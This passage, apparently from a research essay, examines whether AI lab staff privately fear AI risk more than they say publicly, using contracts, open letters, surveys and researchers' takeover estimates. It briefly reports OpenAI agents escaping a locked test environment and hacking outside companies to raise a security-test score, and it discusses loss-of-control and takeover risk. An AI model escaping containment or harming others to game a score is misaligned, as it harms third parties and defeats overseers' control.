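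Sacks repeated the charge after Amodei published a plan on 30 November 2026 that included independent audits, government power to block training or releases, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next. Sacks wrote that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but do not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The mechanism is plausible, since the biggest labs already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)).

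Some people who want regulation also worry about who writes it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In August, Fortune (2026) quoted Amodei responding that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". Whether a rule does that depends on its details. A rule that covers only the largest developers would spare start-ups but miss small downloadable models, which safety advocates also consider risky.

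Sacks's argument about costs could be right even if nobody is lying, because a company can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and still propose rules that hurt its rivals more than itself. Sacks seems to accept this. On a podcast in March 2026, he allowed that Anthropic's motives might be ideological rather than a wish to shut out competitors, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a partisan site. His earlier accusation of fear-mongering was about honesty, and the evidence for it is much weaker.

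If Hinton is right about a company, we would expect it to tell its audiences different things from a company that fits Ng's or Sacks's description:

| Audience | A company that downplays the danger | A company that exaggerates it |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | We have the product under control, and profits are coming | Technology this dangerous must be powerful, and so valuable |
| Regulators | New rules are premature and would slow innovation | Only companies with costly safeguards should build the best models |
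| The public | There is little to worry about | The danger is real, so trust a responsible company to handle it |

An honest company that was frightened of its own technology would say much the same to regulators and the public as one that was exaggerating. The demand for Anthropic's shares also doesn't show whether the company was exaggerating. Amodei's warnings might have worked as advertising, but the investor Paul Kedrosky told Kennedy that buyers were very nervous and saw a last chance to make money before something worse happened.

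As a lobbying strategy, warnings about AI had not achieved much in Washington by the end of 2026. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers had come to see AI leaders as a political liability. VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for oversight. This is some evidence against the idea that companies issue warnings because it benefits them, though the warnings could still have been a strategy that failed.

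One company could also do both, exaggerating the threat from future systems to legislators while playing down the faults of its current product to customers. Whittaker similarly thinks talk of superintelligence distracts people from the harm that a handful of corporations are doing now. A company can also change its message over time. In 2025 Hinton suspected that money had made Sam Altman more reassuring. On the same day as Amodei's plan, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman warned that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that shares people's goals, "may also be beyond our control". Sacks sees a commercial motive behind such warnings. If the profit motive can explain both Altman's reassurance and his alarm, we can't use it to tell which of them he believes.

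## Do AI researchers worry more than they say?

Hinton is right only if many people in the companies see the risk, say less about it in public than they believe, and hold back because of their employer's interests. Contracts and staff letters show the pressure employees were under, and surveys show what researchers will say in confidence. But to show that people are hiding a worry, we also need to know what the same people say in public, and there is little evidence of that.

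### Pressure to keep quiet

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which could be most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, left without signing. Altman said that the threat embarrassed him and that the company had never taken anyone's shares back. Later that month OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause and released most former employees from it.

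This was a much stronger reason to keep quiet than the loyalty Hinton felt at Google. But the agreement covered every kind of criticism, including complaints about pay or management, so we can't tell how many who signed were afraid of AI. It also applied to people who had left, while Hinton was talking mainly about people who still work at the companies.

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of companies that build the most capable AI models published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven signed by name and six anonymously. Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. The signatories asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements that cover risk, let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards and regulators, support open criticism, and not punish people who go public after other routes fail. They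 argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws focus on illegal activity and many of the dangers they feared involved nothing illegal.

Six of the eight signatories who had left their company gave their names, but only one of the five current employees did, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The other four, all at OpenAI, stayed anonymous. This is what we would expect if working at an AI company keeps people quiet, though a sample of 13 volunteers can't show how common that is. The signatories also wrote that the risks could include human extinction and that AI companies had acknowledged these risks. They complained that the companies withheld more specific information, such as what their systems could do and how well their safeguards worked.

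California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, meets some of these demands. Developers may not punish employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a catastrophic danger, and may not use contracts to stop them. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. But these protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, and they do not extend to speaking to the press. A researcher who tells a podcast that she expects AI to take over gets no protection from this law, and no law can remove the loyalty Hinton described.

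### What researchers say in confidence

The best-known survey of AI researchers dates from October 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. They released the results in January 2024 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In one version of a question about AI risk, they asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because some respondents gave very large numbers. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10% or more.

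O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking for a probability of extinction hides researchers' uncertainty and excludes other ways of thinking about risk. In their own survey, run in June and July 2024, they asked people to write down the one thing that worried them most about AI, and got 4,260 usable responses. Only about 3% named existential risk. Another 4% named alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will follow human values and stay under human control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%. Of all respondents, 87% thought that AI's benefits at least balanced its risks.

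The two results are compatible, because a researcher who puts a 5% chance on extinction may still worry more about fraud or fake news, which are already happening. A researcher who says 5% when asked for a number but otherwise rarely thinks about extinction is not hiding a serious fear. The AI Impacts figures alone therefore make hidden concern look more common than it probably is.

O'Donovan's survey also found that researchers in companies were more likely than those in universities to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%). It does not report a difference between the two groups on existential risk. The company researchers were answering an academic questionnaire and had no customers or investors to reassure, so they probably meant what they said. Either their jobs made them more relaxed about AI or relaxed people choose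 such jobs, but in both cases they have less worry to hide.

But that survey's category of "firms" includes every kind of company, and the people Hinton had in mind work at only a handful of them. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on 25 interviews, found that researchers at frontier labs regularly discussed with colleagues whether AI could soon speed up its own development, and that their superiors encouraged them to, while academics were consistently sceptical. This supports Hinton's view that people inside the labs see what may be coming, although they weren't hiding it from one another. Some researchers may also be unconcerned because they know little about the risks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety research were also the least worried about catastrophe.

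Surveys have mostly missed the staff of frontier labs. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts, only nine of whom said they worked at a frontier AI company. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* on the method lists the results as "coming soon". AIWI, which works on AI whistleblowing, has invited staff at six frontier companies to take an anonymous survey and promised a report.

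### How to measure a hidden view

To find out whether lab staff hide their concern, we have to compare their answers in a confidential survey with what the same group says openly. Even an excellent survey would not be enough by itself, because an engineer who says in it that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone might say the same to a journalist. We also need honest answers from people who don't trust a promise of confidentiality, which a list experiment is designed to get.

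Suppose, as a purely hypothetical example, that 1,500 employees of frontier labs take part, and a researcher divides them at random into three groups of 500. People in one group see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with, not which ones. Their average is 1.9. Another group sees the same four statements plus a sensitive one, such as "AI is dangerous enough that my company should stop building it", and averages 2.3. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the extra 0.4 must come from the added statement:

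2.3 − 1.9 = 0.4, so 40% hold the sensitive view.

Nobody, including the researcher, can tell which individuals agreed with the sensitive statement. The remaining group responds to that statement directly, under their own names, and 25% agree. The gap of 15 percentage points is the estimated share of staff who hold the view but won't say so openly.

The method needs many respondents. If the counts typically vary by about one statement from person to person, the margin of error on that gap is about 13 points either way, so the true figure could be from 2 to 28 points. The estimate will also be wrong if the fifth statement changes how people judge the other four. Someone who agrees with all five might report four, because a count of five would reveal that they agree with the fifth. Even a reliable gap would not show why people keep quiet. They could do so because of their employer or because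 they are afraid of sounding foolish.

Neither the AI Impacts survey nor O'Donovan's used this design, so we can't turn their results into an estimate of hidden concern.

### What insiders have said openly

On 30 May 2023, four weeks after Hinton's resignation became public, the heads of three frontier labs signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence public warning that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Decoder reported that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were among the signatories and that LeCun and Meta were not.

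This makes it hard to argue that the labs kept the danger secret. But the statement is one sentence with no probability or date, so a chief executive who signs it commits to very little and can still be reassuring in interviews. The statement's preface also gives Hinton some support, because it says that voicing concern about the most severe risks "can be difficult" and that the statement was meant to help people do it.

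A much larger group signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from AI company employees published on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They warned that progress could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" (reprinted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The letter had 1,134 signatories on the day it was published, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (list copied by GitHub user akrolsmir, 2026, in *Pacing the Frontier*). By early August, Willison (2026) gave the number as 1,324.

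The signatories did not all share the same fear. In the comments that akrolsmir copied, Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them "insane and suicidal". We therefore can't assume that everyone who signed fears an AI takeover, and we know nothing about the views of employees who didn't sign.

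On the first day of the 2026 letter, 267 people, almost a quarter, signed anonymously. Four out of five of the current employees behind the 2024 letter had withheld their names, but signing the two letters carried different risks. The 2024 signatories accused employers of silencing people, while the 2026 signatories, who included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, asked a government for help. Signing alongside your boss is fairly safe, yet 267 people still withheld their names, which suggests that some of them saw a risk in being named, although they may have been thinking of online abuse or future employers.

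The most direct support for Hinton from anyone else came six weeks later, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and posted a warning on X. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down what they tell journalists to seem reasonable, but that he heard "the same people express fear privately", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

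Coxon was comparing what the same people say to two audiences, and he was in a position to hear both. Surveys and contracts can't provide that comparison. But he named nobody and gave no example of a softened statement, so readers can't judge how large the difference is. He also didn't describe the whole industry this way. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon said staff at Anthropic understood the risks well, while those at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". If he is right about OpenAI, many people there have little fear to hide.

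His own behaviour fits Hinton's account of how a job affects what a person says. He signed *Pacing the Frontier* under his own name while he worked at Anthropic, but did not accuse the company of acting irresponsibly until he resigned.

The people who backed Coxon still worked at Anthropic, which makes this pattern less clear. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence aligned with human aims. Samuel Marks, another research lead, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that a third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Their posts show that Anthropic employees can talk about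 extinction in public, at least when their chief executive does too. Marks's remark also supports a narrower version of Hinton's claim, in which mainly senior people see the danger.

Coxon was the only former Anthropic employee among the four, although Axios called him one of "three Anthropic researchers" in its report on the warnings. Paul Christiano issued a separate warning on 9 September, the day he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. He heads the Alignment Research Center and used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and said the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make that risk acceptable.

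Amodei called for a slowdown the same month, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call. By then the heads of several leading labs were openly asking for limits on their own industry. They may still have been more frightened than they admitted, but their public and private views could no longer differ as much.

### Did concern surface, or did it grow?

Researchers who publicly warned about AI in 2026 may have been saying what they had believed for years, or they may have become more worried as AI improved. Confidential estimates should have been high long before the warnings if the first explanation is right, while private opinion should have changed as well if the second is.

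Some evidence suggests that researchers were concerned before they said so publicly. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, which ended months before ChatGPT appeared, the median respondent already gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was about losing control of AI. Few researchers were saying such things in public then, but few people were asking them to, so their silence doesn't necessarily mean they were hiding their views. The median on the extinction question was still 5% in 2023. A comparable figure for 2026 would show whether it has risen since.

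Some signatories of the July letter seemed to think their colleagues privately agreed with them. Jeff Klingner of Google hoped that coordination would become possible once people at different labs, and in China and the United States, saw that everyone else also wanted to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Even without pressure from an employer, people can keep a common worry to themselves because each thinks few others share it.

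The evidence that concern grew is stronger for 2026. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies while trying to raise their score on a security test. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused its training. The staff letter appeared a week later, and Walker Smith of Meta cited the breakout as his reason for wanting more time. Matthew Rahtz, who had tested AI capabilities at Google for three years, wrote that the recent pace "has been a shock". Axios reporters who had talked to dozens of insiders for months found them "increasingly spooked". Those conversations are a rare record of private opinion over time, and they suggest that the fear itself increased.

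Christiano had not been hiding his concern. In April 2023 he published a 22% estimate for an AI takeover, without tying it to a particular year. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November he said the risk of a takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. He was giving a rough order of magnitude, which might also fit the 4% figure from September. The biggest change seems to be in how soon he thinks a takeover could happen.

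Much of what shocked people in September had long been public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) pointed out that Hinton and Musk had given similar odds, and that in 2025 Amodei had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Coxon's post still drew more than 100 million views, compared with 6.1 million for a similar one by Jan Leike when he left OpenAI in 2024. Lichtenberg suggests that anger about data centres had prepared the audience, and that repetition can make a claim seem more convincing. The size of the reaction is therefore better evidence of what the public had noticed than of what researchers had concealed.

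Growing concern probably explains most of the timing, but it does not explain why Coxon found the same people calmer in the press than in private. At Anthropic, where the chief executive had already given a 25% chance of disaster, the difference may have been mostly one of tone. The difference could be larger at a company whose leaders say less, but Coxon's only other employer was OpenAI, where he thought staff had not taken the danger seriously enough.
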